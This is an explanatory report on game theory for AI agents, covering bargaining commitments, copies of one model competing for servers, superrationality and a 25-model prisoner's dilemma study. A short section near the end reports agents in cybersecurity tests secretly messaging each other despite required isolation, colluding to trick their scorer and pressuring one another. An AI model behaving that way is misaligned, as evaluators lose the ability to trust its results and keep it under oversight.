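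Sometimes one side can make such a promise alone. In their contract example, Alice can hide loopholes in the fine print, so Bob insists on a simple contract that is worse for both. If Alice publicly promises to leave out loopholes, and she would lose more than she gained by breaking the promise, Bob no longer needs the simple contract. Both then get 1 point more than before at every combination of demands.

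A token game works for harder cases. Each party writes down a move, and they all reveal their moves at the same time. The moves have no direct effect, but the parties have promised to act on the result in a particular way. Sauerberg and Oesterheld imagine two countries that dispute part of a seaway and can assert their claims by diplomatic announcement or with a navy. Claiming the whole seaway is normally a bad idea because it causes international outrage, but as part of an agreement it makes extra value available.

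| Moves written down | Payoffs without agreement | Payoffs with agreement | What the countries then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | 20% share the disputed part; 40% each for one country taking the whole seaway |
| First navy, second announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | First country takes the whole seaway with probability 2/3, second with 1/3 |
| Both navy | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | 50% share the disputed part; 50% war |

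Every payoff v has become 0.6v + 2, which leaves the strategic problem unchanged and lowers no payoff. A public lottery selects the action, and everyone can see whether the countries carry it out. The players can have any kind of mind, since nobody has to adopt false preferences. But the threat in the token game has to be real. The countries must promise to fight a war half the time if both write "navy", and both would then prefer to break the promise.

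Altered instructions can also help in some cases where token games can't. In the platform game, matching on A gives the companies 10 and 7, and matching on B gives them 7 and 10. Neither result can improve for one company without hurting the other, so an agreement must leave both results unchanged. Any rescaling of the form used above that leaves 7 and 10 unchanged also leaves 0 unchanged, so a mismatch must stay worthless. If the companies could instead make their agents treat a mismatch as worthless when a coin toss would actually choose the platform, each company would average 8.5 after a mismatch. An extension in the 2022 paper covers such instructions, but they bring back the problem of checking the agents' real goals.

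Readable instructions can also do harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that they might make aggressive commitments, such as deploying a stubborn agent, more attractive.

### Would agents play the two games alike?

The guarantee fails if agents treat equivalent games differently. Suppose that in the armed game, Aliceland would have demanded and Bobbesia would have yielded. If Bobbesia's agent is bolder in the unarmed game because nobody can get hurt, both sides demand, and Aliceland gets 1 instead of 2.

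Evidence from language models is mixed. Relabelling the options didn't change how GPT-4 played the battle of the sexes, but GPT-4o once gave differences in capitalisation as a reason to play safe in the stag hunt. Neither test required a model to care about a penalty it knew was fictitious, which is harder than ignoring labels. Principals could test their own agents by giving them both versions many times, though similar average behaviour would not prove that the choices match in each case.

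Oesterheld and Conitzer recognise that focal points are a difficulty because they make labels matter. They suggest, as a possible reply, that any relevant context should count as part of the game, so games with different contexts are not equivalent. This answers the difficulty but limits where the theory applies, since a desert with armies and a desert without them are different contexts. They also assume that agents never choose an option that is worse than some other option whatever the other agents do. This assumption is less plausible if the agents meet repeatedly or can make further commitments.

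### How often improvements exist, and who gains

Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 two-player games with random payoffs, giving each player between three and nine options, and counted how many had a safe Pareto improvement.

| Type of agreement | Improvement exists | Only one side can gain | Both can gain and prefer the same one | Both can gain but prefer different ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
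| Altered payoffs for agents | 6.4% | 0% | 6.2% | 0.2% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 33.0% | 4.9% | 8.4% |

Payments make a large difference, but mostly by adding agreements that benefit only one side. In an asymmetric version of chicken, the first player gets 6 and the second gets 1 when the first dares and the second swerves. The best agreement raises the first player's payoff in every other case and leaves all of the second player's payoffs unchanged, so the second player has no reason to sign. The first can't offer a fee for signing, because it would then get less than 6 in the case that the agreement doesn't improve. Random payoffs may also be a poor guide to real principals' disputes, so the percentages are more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how often one will apply.

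Involving an outside buyer can create gains that payments between the players alone can't. In the symmetric version of chicken, the players could promise always to choose an outcome with a total payoff of 6 and use payments to reproduce the results of a token game. If both dare in the token game, each must end up with −9, so together they pay 24 to an outsider who has bought the right to it. Both dare one time in 36 in the mixed equilibrium, so the right is worth 2/3. The players split the sale price, which raises their total expected payoff from 5.33 to 6. The buyer must have no influence on play, since it profits when both dare.

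When several improvements are available, the principals again have to coordinate, this time on which improvement to adopt. Suppose the demand game had a second unarmed arrangement under which Aliceland got the desert whenever both sides demanded it. Aliceland would prefer that arrangement, and Bobbesia would prefer the original one. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a principal can accept whichever improvement the other side proposes, because the principal will still do at least as well as before. The instructions then need a rule for the case where both sides wait for a proposal.

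Two principals who each insist on their own version of the instructions could do worse than if they had never tried this approach. If both sets of instructions order an armed demand whenever the other side's don't match, both countries send armies and war is certain. Falling back on the original game would avoid this but also weaken the deterrent against a country that submits a rigid demand.

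## Copies of one model competing for a limited resource

Two copies of a text-matching program cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma because they are identical, but being identical is a disadvantage when agents need to make different choices. Suppose two companies each have an agent that must send a job to server A or server B. Each server can process only one job, and if both agents choose the same server, both jobs fail.

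| Two servers | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Agent 1: B | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

There are two pure equilibria, one for each way the agents can split up. Swapping the names of agent 2's options would turn this into the invoice game from the first section, so the two games are equivalent in any theory that ignores names. But the names matter for copies of the same model, because any habit that makes them match in the invoice game makes them collide here.

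### Three ways to choose a server

A deterministic agent always gives the same answer to the same input. Two deterministic copies with the same instructions therefore pick the same server every time and earn nothing. Ballestero and colleagues prove more generally that such copies get the lowest possible payoff when a game rewards different choices and the highest possible when it rewards matching ones.

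If each agent tosses a fair coin, they split up half the time and average a payoff of 0.5, as in the invoice game. This is a symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which all players randomise with the same probabilities. It is also the best that copies can do if they see the same input and choose separately. If each picks A with probability p, they split up with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. Copies that pick A 90 per cent of the time split up only 18 per cent of the time.

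A shared random signal does better, as the coin toss did in the battle of the sexes. Suppose a third party tosses a coin and tells agent 1 to use A and agent 2 to use B on heads, and the reverse on tails. If both agents follow the advice, each earns 1. If only one ignores it, they collide. The economist Robert Aumann introduced the concept of correlated equilibrium in 1974. In a correlated equilibrium, a device draws a combination of choices with known probabilities and sends each player only its own choice, and no player gains by deviating if the others comply. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the device draws each player's choice independently.

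The signal works because the agents receive different advice. If both copies see only that the coin landed heads, and neither knows whether it is agent 1 or agent 2, they will react the same way and collide.

### The bar experiment

In 1994 the economist W. Brian Arthur described a larger version of the problem using El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that is worth visiting only when it isn't crowded. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) gave this problem to groups of three or four language models for 30 to 100 rounds. Each agent chose to go or stay home, knowing the bar's capacity and recent attendance. An agent earned 1 point for going when attendance was within capacity or for staying home when it wasn't, and lost 1 point otherwise.

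| Four agents, capacity two | Rounds with overcrowding |
|---|---|
| Larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 72.5% |
| Smaller models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku) | 53.8% |
| Coin flips | 31.25% |
| Symmetric mixed equilibrium | 57% |

The more capable models overcrowded the bar more than twice as often as coin flips would have. Mori and Johnson warn that the comparison with smaller models may be confounded, because the runs also differed in other ways, such as the agents' assigned personalities. All of these models are now old.

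Self-interested agents would not flip coins either. If the other three agents toss coins, going averages 0 points and staying averages −0.75, so an agent maximising its own score, as instructed, will go. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each agent goes with probability 0.65 and the bar is overcrowded 57 per cent of the time. The smaller models were therefore close to the equilibrium, and only the larger ones did clearly worse.

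Mori and Johnson attribute the overcrowding to similar reasoning, which makes agents move together. Correlation does make attendance more variable. If every pair of agents has correlation ρ, the variance is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times what it would be with N independent agents, so it quadruples when four agents always make the same choice. But correlation alone can't explain overcrowding in 72.5 per cent of rounds. If average attendance equals the capacity of two, the bar can be overcrowded in at most two thirds of rounds, with three agents going in those rounds and nobody in the rest. The larger models' average attendance must therefore have been above two.

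The results for groups with a single personality also suggest this. With three agents and a capacity of one, groups of "optimists" overcrowded the bar in 89 per cent of rounds and groups of cautious agents in 25 per cent, although the agents' choices were almost uncorrelated from round to round in both. Three independent agents that each went 80 per cent of the time would overcrowd the bar about as often as the optimists did.

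The paper's breakdown of individual behaviour is hard to reconcile with its headline overcrowding rate of 72.5 per cent. Overcrowding takes at least three of the four agents, so the average agent must have joined a crowd in at least 54 per cent of rounds. Yet Mori and Johnson place 19 of the 20 agents from their four-agent runs with larger models in a category whose members joined a crowd in 21 per cent of rounds on average.

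Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, ran a similar game with seven agents built on very small models. When capacity was less than about half the number of agents, independent random choices overloaded the resource least, and identical agents that learned from results overloaded it most. With more capacity, varied agents that learned did best. Johnson concludes that seven electric cars sharing two charging stations should run identical cheap software. However, the agents that did best under scarcity were independent random number generators set to match the capacity, so the result supports independent randomness rather than identical models.

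### Sixteen agents and two servers

Experiments with newer models show more clearly that copies move together. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 16 copies of a model each had one job to finish before a deadline. Server A could process six jobs a round and server B two. When copies of GPT-6 Luna could see how many requests each server had received, all 16 chose A, the ten whose requests failed all switched to B, and the eight still waiting all went back to A. All 12 groups followed this sequence. When the counts were hidden, copies whose requests failed mostly tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner.

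In another test, server A had failed and then recovered, but its status report still listed it as unavailable. Nine agents remained, with one round left. Ezaki and colleagues told them that A might recover and showed them a record of a job A had just completed. In all 24 trials with Claude Haiku 5.5, all nine agents chose A. Six jobs succeeded and server B went unused, although the servers could have processed eight. The record still helped overall, because most agents avoided A without it.

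Self-interest doesn't explain why server B was idle. With the other eight agents on A, an agent had a 67 per cent chance of success there but was certain to succeed on B. Seven agents on A and two on B would have been an equilibrium that used all the capacity.

### Conformity in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes similar behaviour in less controlled settings. When 30 agents built on the same model started work on a game at the same time, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in a shared code repository) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop that set no subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

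Another experiment asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that submitted requests 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could communicate settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

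Anthropic attributes all of these failures to conformity, but the evidence is strongest for the branch names. An agent in a queue usually gains by asking more often whatever the others do, so agents with nothing in common could flood it too. Self-interest also predicts defection in many versions of the prisoner's dilemma, so similarity may explain why the agents all defected at once but not why they defected. Anthropic doesn't report how often the flooding occurred or compare these groups with groups of different models.

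### What equilibrium analysis leaves out

In the last round of Ezaki and colleagues' test, one agent would gain by switching to B while the others stayed on A, so equilibrium analysis predicts that some agents will leave A. But if one agent works this out and switches, its eight copies may do the same. The whole group would then move to B instead of splitting between A and B, and only two jobs would succeed.

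The usual assumption that players randomise independently can also mislead. Copies may be independent in the narrow sense that each samples its own answer, but they all sample from the same probabilities, which may strongly favour one option. Someone who doesn't know which option the model favours can then learn a lot about one copy's choice by seeing another's. Ballestero and colleagues found that copies of a model gave the same answer 58 per cent of the time with no reward for matching, compared with 14 per cent for people. Copies of one model, Gemma 3 27B, matched 93 per cent of the time even when they were rewarded for differing.

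This correlation also differs from the kind in Aumann's equilibrium. Similarity puts the probability on outcomes in which the agents choose the same action, whereas Aumann's device can put all of it on outcomes in which they choose different ones.

### Superrationality in the prisoner's dilemma

If matching is the likely result, copies should do well in games where matching is good for everyone. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter applied this idea, which he called superrationality, to the prisoner's dilemma in the 1980s. Two players who know that they reason identically know they will reach the same answer. So in the payoff matrix from the first section, they will either both cooperate and get 3 each, or both defect and get 2 each. Hofstadter concluded that they should cooperate.

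The objection comes from causal decision theory, under which an agent should judge an action by what it causes. An agent's choice has no effect on its copy's choice, and defecting scores 2 points more whatever the copy does. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should instead judge an action by what it would expect if it took that action, and cooperating is strong evidence that the copy will cooperate too. Proponents of the two theories agree on the facts, including the correlation between the copies' choices, but disagree about whether an agent should hold its copy's choice fixed when comparing its own options. The same dispute arises over Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor has put a large prize in a box only if it predicted that the player would leave a smaller prize behind.

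*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) extends the evidential argument to agents that are similar but not identical. Let b be the probability that the other agent makes the same change as this one. Starting from mutual defection, an agent that switches to cooperation expects 3b, which is more than the 2 it gets from mutual defection if b is above two thirds. Starting from mutual cooperation, an agent that switches to defection expects 2b + 5(1 − b), which is less than the 3 it gets from mutual cooperation if b is above two thirds. The resulting equilibrium concept reduces to Nash equilibrium when b is 0, and when b is 1 the players choose whichever shared strategy is best for them all.

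In the server game, the best shared strategy is for each copy to toss a coin. Superrational copies would therefore get an average payoff of 0.5, the same as in the ordinary symmetric equilibrium. Because they know they are copies, they can work out that they need to choose different servers, but not which copy should take which server.

Kundu and colleagues also told nine models how similar they were to their opponent, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, and had them play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Six models always defected at 0 and always cooperated at 100, reaching full cooperation between 60 and 80. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, often reasoning like a causal decision theorist. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 per cent of trials at a score of 80 but in none at 100. The models' written reasoning mostly concerned their own payoff, so they probably didn't cooperate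 out of concern for the other player.

Some models cooperated without good evidence of similarity. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku cooperated in response to a high similarity score even when the researchers said it came from comparing random coin tosses. An opponent could exploit such a model by giving it a false score.

### Choosing an agent for its similarity

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* avoids the philosophical dispute by giving the choice to the principals. Suppose each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while an agent that defects alone gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each principal gives its agent a threshold. The agents don't see each other's threshold. Each sees the sum of the gap between the two thresholds and a random number from 0 to 1, and cooperates if that sum is no higher than its own threshold.

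If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. If principal 1 lowers its threshold to 0.9, the gap becomes 0.1. Its own agent then defects 20 per cent of the time and the other agent 10 per cent. Each defection gives the defector's side 1 point and takes 3 from the other side, so principal 1 gains 0.2 from its own agent's defections and loses 0.3 from the other agent's. Neither principal benefits from changing its threshold alone, so setting both to 1 is an ordinary Nash equilibrium between the principals. A causal decision theorist can accept this equilibrium, because lowering the threshold causes the other agent to defect more.

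Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and learning agents tended to reach it. In a more complex version of the game, all 26 pairs that started from scratch ended close to mutual defection. Other agents were first trained to do well against both copies of themselves and random opponents. When these agents were then paired, 26 of the 28 pairs settled on partial cooperation. Such cooperation isn't always welcome, since it could also help identical sellers keep prices high.

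### Randomness and roles

Deliberate randomness is the simplest way to stop copies from colliding. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, helped copies differ in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, but it also made them worse at matching when they needed to. Even at extreme temperatures, copies were worse at differing than people were. Copies also did better when told to list many valid answers and then choose one at random. Mori and Johnson suggest that a language model could set the probabilities while ordinary software makes the random choice.

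Choosing at random does not always prevent collisions, however. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) considers two agents that must collect eight objects and fail whenever both reach for the same one. If they choose with the same probabilities, they avoid a collision on the first step at most seven eighths of the time and finish in the minimum four steps at most 27 per cent of the time, whatever model they use.

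Assigned roles can remove this limit, but only if the agents know what the roles imply. Yuan and colleagues called one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower" without explaining the roles, and the pairs never completed the task when their output had no randomness. Asking each agent to predict its partner's choice improved performance when they had to take different objects, but reduced it when they had to choose the same one. The predictions were right more than 90 per cent of the time when the agents needed to match, and only about 30 per cent of the time when they needed to differ.

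The researchers then asked each agent to work out whether the task required matching, dividing the objects or taking turns, and which part belonged to its role. Success averaged 99.6 per cent across the three kinds of task, compared with 71.1 per cent for prediction. The agents had ten steps, so they could recover from some early collisions.

A role can be as simple as a number. Ezaki and colleagues gave agents numbers without explaining their purpose. With GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, groups spread out over the servers and completed more jobs when their members had different numbers than when all had the same one. Sinishaw and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in a game that rewarded copies for choosing differently, on a scale where coin flips score 0 and the best result scores 1. Copies with identical input can't score that high, so the GPT-5.6 Luna copies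 probably used the fact that one was player 1 and the other player 2. Several smaller open-weight models scored below −0.5 in the same game.

### A shared forum

Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on protocols, such as how often each may submit a job. A forum could also break ties, because one agent's post usually appears first and the others can respond to it. But communication alone was not enough in Anthropic's own tests. The agents that defected together could talk to each other, as could the members of another group who each had to create something impressive, and more than half of that group chose one of the same two kinds of software project. Anthropic adds that a forum's success depends on the agents' instructions and their willingness to collaborate.

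### "What if everybody does that?"

Universalisation means judging an action by what would happen if everyone did the same. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) tested it on language models that shared a resource such as a fishery. It added a reminder to each agent's memory that the stock would fall next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. On average, the resource lasted four months longer with the reminder. The reminder also gave the agents the sustainable limit, so part of the benefit may have come from their not having to calculate it. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), the reminder did not help the Llama 2 models or Qwen 2.5 7B in the fishery.

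These experiments changed what the agents read, so they don't show whether training could make agents universalise habitually. The Centre for Human Progress's *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026) describes a project by the psychologist Sydney Levine, who has studied this kind of reasoning in children, and Michael Muthukrishna, who studies cultural evolution. They plan to measure how reliably AI agents reason about rules and agreements, but have reported no training results.

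The question also has to be about a rule, not just an action. With two agents and two servers, choosing the same server fails, whether it is A or B. If each agent tosses a coin, they end up on different servers half the time. The rule "agent 1 uses A and agent 2 uses B" works every time, provided each agent knows its number.

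## The prisoner's dilemma played by 25 language models

Copies of a model can use their similarity as a reason to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Agents from different developers usually can't, but they may meet repeatedly, and then each has to consider how the other will respond to its choices.

In the standard version used by Affonso, each agent gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The agents know from the start that they will play ten rounds, and they see all earlier choices.

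### Backward induction

In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so a player that cares only about its own points defects. Two such players also defect in every round of a 10-round game. In round 10, they defect because there is no later round in which the other player could punish them. Since they will defect in round 10 whatever happens in round 9, neither has a reason to cooperate in round 9 either. The same argument applies to round 8, and so on back to round 1.

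This reasoning from the last decision to the first is called backward induction. It predicts ten rounds of mutual defection and 10 points each, although ten rounds of cooperation would give each player 30. People don't play this way in the experiments Affonso cites. They cooperate less as the game goes on, but 10 to 20 per cent typically still cooperate in the last round.

In *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982), David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that even selfish players may cooperate for most of the game if they are slightly unsure what type of opponent they face. Suppose agent 1 thinks agent 2 might be a tit-for-tat program, which copies its opponent's last move. Otherwise, agent 2 is selfish and will defect in the last two rounds. If the agents have cooperated so far and two rounds remain, agent 1 has these options:

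| Agent 1's last two moves | Total against tit-for-tat | Total against a selfish agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, then defect | 3 + 5 = 8 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Defect twice | 5 + 1 = 6 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

Cooperating once more gains 2 points against tit-for-tat and loses 1 against a selfish agent, so it is worthwhile if the chance that the opponent plays tit-for-tat is above one third.

A selfish agent 2 then has a reason to hide its type. Suppose three rounds remain and agent 1 will cooperate until it sees a defection or reaches the last round. If agent 2 defects immediately, it gets 5, 1 and 1, a total of 7. If it cooperates once and then defects, it gets 3, 5 and 1, a total of 9. Kreps and his co-authors proved that in a long game, even a small chance of facing tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation until near the end. But in the last round a selfish player has no reputation left to protect and defects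 whoever it faces, so cooperation in round 10 needs a different explanation.

### What the 25 models did

Affonso's study, published in April 2026, covered models from seven developers in 38 games and 51,906 trials. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time in single-round experiments.

The models differed much less in coordination than in cooperation. The coefficient of variation, which is the spread of a set of scores divided by their average, was 0.06 for coordination and about 0.5 for cooperation, as calculated from the published rates. It was also low, at 0.11, for games that test how many steps ahead a player reasons. Differences in strategic skill therefore don't seem to explain the differences in cooperation.

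| Model | Overall cooperation | After opponent cooperated | After opponent defected | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 88.7% | 8.8% | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
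| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% | 12.8% | 5.5% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

These rates pool ten games, only four of which are prisoner's dilemmas. The others include public-goods games and the bar problem, in which staying home can be the selfish choice. The rates also depend on the opponents. Nine of the larger models played only against fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat or constant defection, and only once in each combination. Claude Opus 4.6 played much like tit-for-tat, so its overall rate would have been higher against opponents that defected less.

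### The final round

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated about as often in the tenth and final round as in the ninth. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also cooperated in more than half of their final rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54 per cent of its ninth rounds but in none of its 61 tenth rounds.

Gemini 3 Pro played as a selfish player would against tit-for-tat. Cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting earns 32 points, while starting to defect one round earlier, or never defecting, earns 30. Affonso compares this pattern to the reputation-building that Kreps and his co-authors described. The comparison is reasonable because the prompt described the opponent only as another player, which left the opponent's type uncertain.

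Reputation can't explain why the Claude models cooperated in the final round. Affonso suggests that their training made cooperation something they value for its own sake, and notes that fairness and mutual benefit still appeared in their written reasoning in that round. But he concedes that they may not apply backward induction. The final-round figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is based on just 72 games.

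### Developers and generations

Affonso calls a model's developer the best predictor of how cooperative it is. This holds mainly for Anthropic, whose four larger models cooperated between 69 and 71.5 per cent of the time. OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5 to 53.7 per cent and Google's from 8.3 to 56.8, so the developer is a poor predictor for their models.

The smaller models from OpenAI and Google changed in opposite directions:

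| Developer | Earlier model | Intermediate model | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini: 50.3% | GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5% | GPT-5 Mini: 6.3% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 8.3% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 28.5% | Gemini 3 Flash: 56.8% |

Affonso also reports that OpenAI's cooperation rate fell 33-fold, from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano. He then warns that a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often. This is a mistake, because the defection rate roughly doubled, from 49.7 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 93.7 per cent for GPT-5 Mini and 98.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano.

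Neither trend held for every model. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 35.7 per cent of the time, well below Gemini 3 Pro. A company therefore can't assume that an upgrade will preserve its agent's behaviour or continue the latest trend.

The gap between Anthropic's small and large models is also hard to interpret. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 per cent of the time, about 30 percentage points less than the larger models. But Haiku's opponents included the language models that habitually defected. In half of the rounds used to measure Haiku's responses, its opponent had just defected, compared with 28 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Even after its opponent cooperated, Haiku cooperated less than the larger models did, at 68.5 per cent, so the opponents probably account for only part of the gap.

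### Why another study found almost no cooperation

In the same month, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, reported that recent models defected almost every time. Two of their models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, were also in Affonso's study, where Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in the first round of every game. The experiments differed in several ways:

| | Affonso | Tewolde and colleagues |
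|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | Usually ten, announced in advance | One in the basic version |
| Goal in the prompt | None in the published example | Maximise your own total points |
| Form of answer | One option | A probability for each option |
| Opponents | Fixed strategies; for 16 models, also language models | Language models |

With only one round, a model has no reputation to build, and the instruction to maximise its own points rules out counting the other player's. The models cooperated much more when Tewolde and colleagues repeated the games with the same instruction, so the number of rounds matters. But older results suggest that a single round isn't enough by itself to make a model defect. In Li and Shirado's *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated in all 100 runs of a single-round prisoner's dilemma and GPT-4o in 95.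 In Tewolde and colleagues' single-round version, GPT-4o cooperated only about half the time. The stated goal is a likely reason for the difference, though the two studies also described the game differently.

### Reasoning and free-riding

Li and Shirado were mainly interested in whether reasoning before answering makes models less cooperative. In three of the four model families they tested, the reasoning version cooperated less by a wide margin or hardly at all:

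| Model without extended reasoning | Cooperated | Reasoning counterpart | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 of 100 | o1 | 16 of 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 of 100 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 3 of 100 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 of 100 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0 of 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 of 100 | The same model with extended thinking | 96 of 100 |

Paired models can differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also varied how much GPT-4o reasoned. In a single-round public-goods game, it contributed 96 per cent of the time when it answered directly and 33 per cent of the time after 15 reasoning steps. However, GPT-4o generated the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to ensure its self-interest. Part of the effect may therefore come from adding a selfish goal rather than from longer reasoning.

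*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern over 15 rounds. Seven copies of a model played a public-goods game in which each received 20 tokens a round and contributions were multiplied by 1.6. Agents could join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another. In such a group, each agent earned 52 tokens a round before any rewards or punishments if everyone contributed everything, and 40 if nobody contributed.

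The researchers counted an agent as a free-rider in any round where it contributed five tokens or fewer. The free-riding rate was 69 per cent for o1-mini, 51 per cent for o1-preview and zero for all four models without extended reasoning. The prompt stated no goal, but o1-mini justified contributing nothing as a way to maximise its own payoff.

Free-riding did not always increase with more reasoning. The reasoning model o3-mini free-rode 7 per cent of the time at its low reasoning setting, never at medium and 30 per cent of the time at high. At medium it mostly contributed a moderate amount, so it wasn't fully cooperative. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini's high setting each come from a single run.

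Reasoning makes less difference in newer models. In Affonso's study, turning on reasoning changed Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate by half a percentage point and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by two. Tewolde and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash defected with or without reasoning. They speculate that developers now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models, so even a model that answers directly may have learned that defection is the selfish choice.

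### Agents that gave up their own task

Outside such games, some agents have risked failing their own task to help others. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests found a way to exchange messages, although they were supposed to work in isolation. Many worked together to trick the program that would score them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes agents that took this risk by running experiments for the group. In several cases, the experiment crashed or ended the agent's own run.

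The agents that appeared to sacrifice themselves may not have given up much. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little budget left, and sometimes put them under considerable pressure. Many agents had impossible tasks or believed the scorer would disqualify them because they had already seen the answer. Even a selfish agent might agree to help if it expected to fail anyway, since it would lose nothing. Cases where the agent still had a chance of passing are better evidence of concern for others.

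i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), a November news report, gives three possible explanations from Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University. Training models to be agreeable may make them easy to persuade. They may have absorbed examples of solidarity from human writing. Or developers may have rewarded groups of agents for a shared result. Rubin presents these as hypotheses, and METR's account doesn't settle the matter, since it describes both agents that volunteered and agents that gave in to pressure.

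### Does cooperation refute equilibrium analysis?

Tewolde and colleagues make the usual assumption that an agent's payoff captures everything it cares about, and they note that their games are dilemmas only if this holds. If an agent also cares about the other player's points, the numbers in the prompt are not its real payoffs, and it may not be in a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose an agent gives each of its own points a weight of 1 and each of the other player's points a weight of w. With Affonso's payoffs, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 5, so the agent cooperates if w is above two thirds. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w, so it cooperates if w is above one quarter. An agent with w above two thirds therefore cooperates whatever the other player does, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium between two such agents.

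This simple form of altruism doesn't fit Claude Opus 4.6, which rarely cooperated after a defection. Its behavior does fit an agent that values mutual cooperation at an extra 3 points. For that agent, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 6 points and defecting against one is worth 5, while defecting is still better against a defector. These payoffs make the game a stag hunt, in which cooperating in the final round can be an equilibrium.

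The objection is that payoffs chosen to match behaviour after the fact predict very little. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in 14 per cent of rounds after its opponent cooperated and in 22 per cent after its opponent defected. Affonso says this corresponds to no equilibrium strategy. But an altruist that gave its opponent's payoff between one quarter and two thirds of the weight of its own would cooperate only with defectors, if it expected them to repeat their last move. If concern for others can explain both Claude's pattern and its opposite, finding payoffs that fit is not evidence that a model has them.

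A better test is to estimate the payoffs from one game and use them to predict behaviour in another. Affonso's results give this approach mixed support. GPT-5 Nano was the least cooperative model and also scored lowest in games that involve trusting another player with money, while Claude models scored high on both cooperation and trust. But Llama 3.3 70B had a high trust score and a low cooperation rate. Cooperative models also did not generally demand less when bargaining, although the demands of Anthropic's models were at the lower end of the range.

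If Claude Sonnet 4.5 defected because it was told to maximise its own points, then its payoffs depend partly on its prompt. Equilibrium analysis can still predict what such an agent will do, but only for a particular prompt.

### What a principal should want

An agent that cooperates can cost its principal points, but the amount depends on who it meets. These are the principal's totals over ten rounds with Affonso's payoffs:

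| Principal's agent | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner plays tit-for-tat but defects in round 10 | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 27 | 9 |
| Tit-for-tat, but defects in round 10 | 32 | 28 | 9 |
| Always defects | 14 | 14 | 10 |

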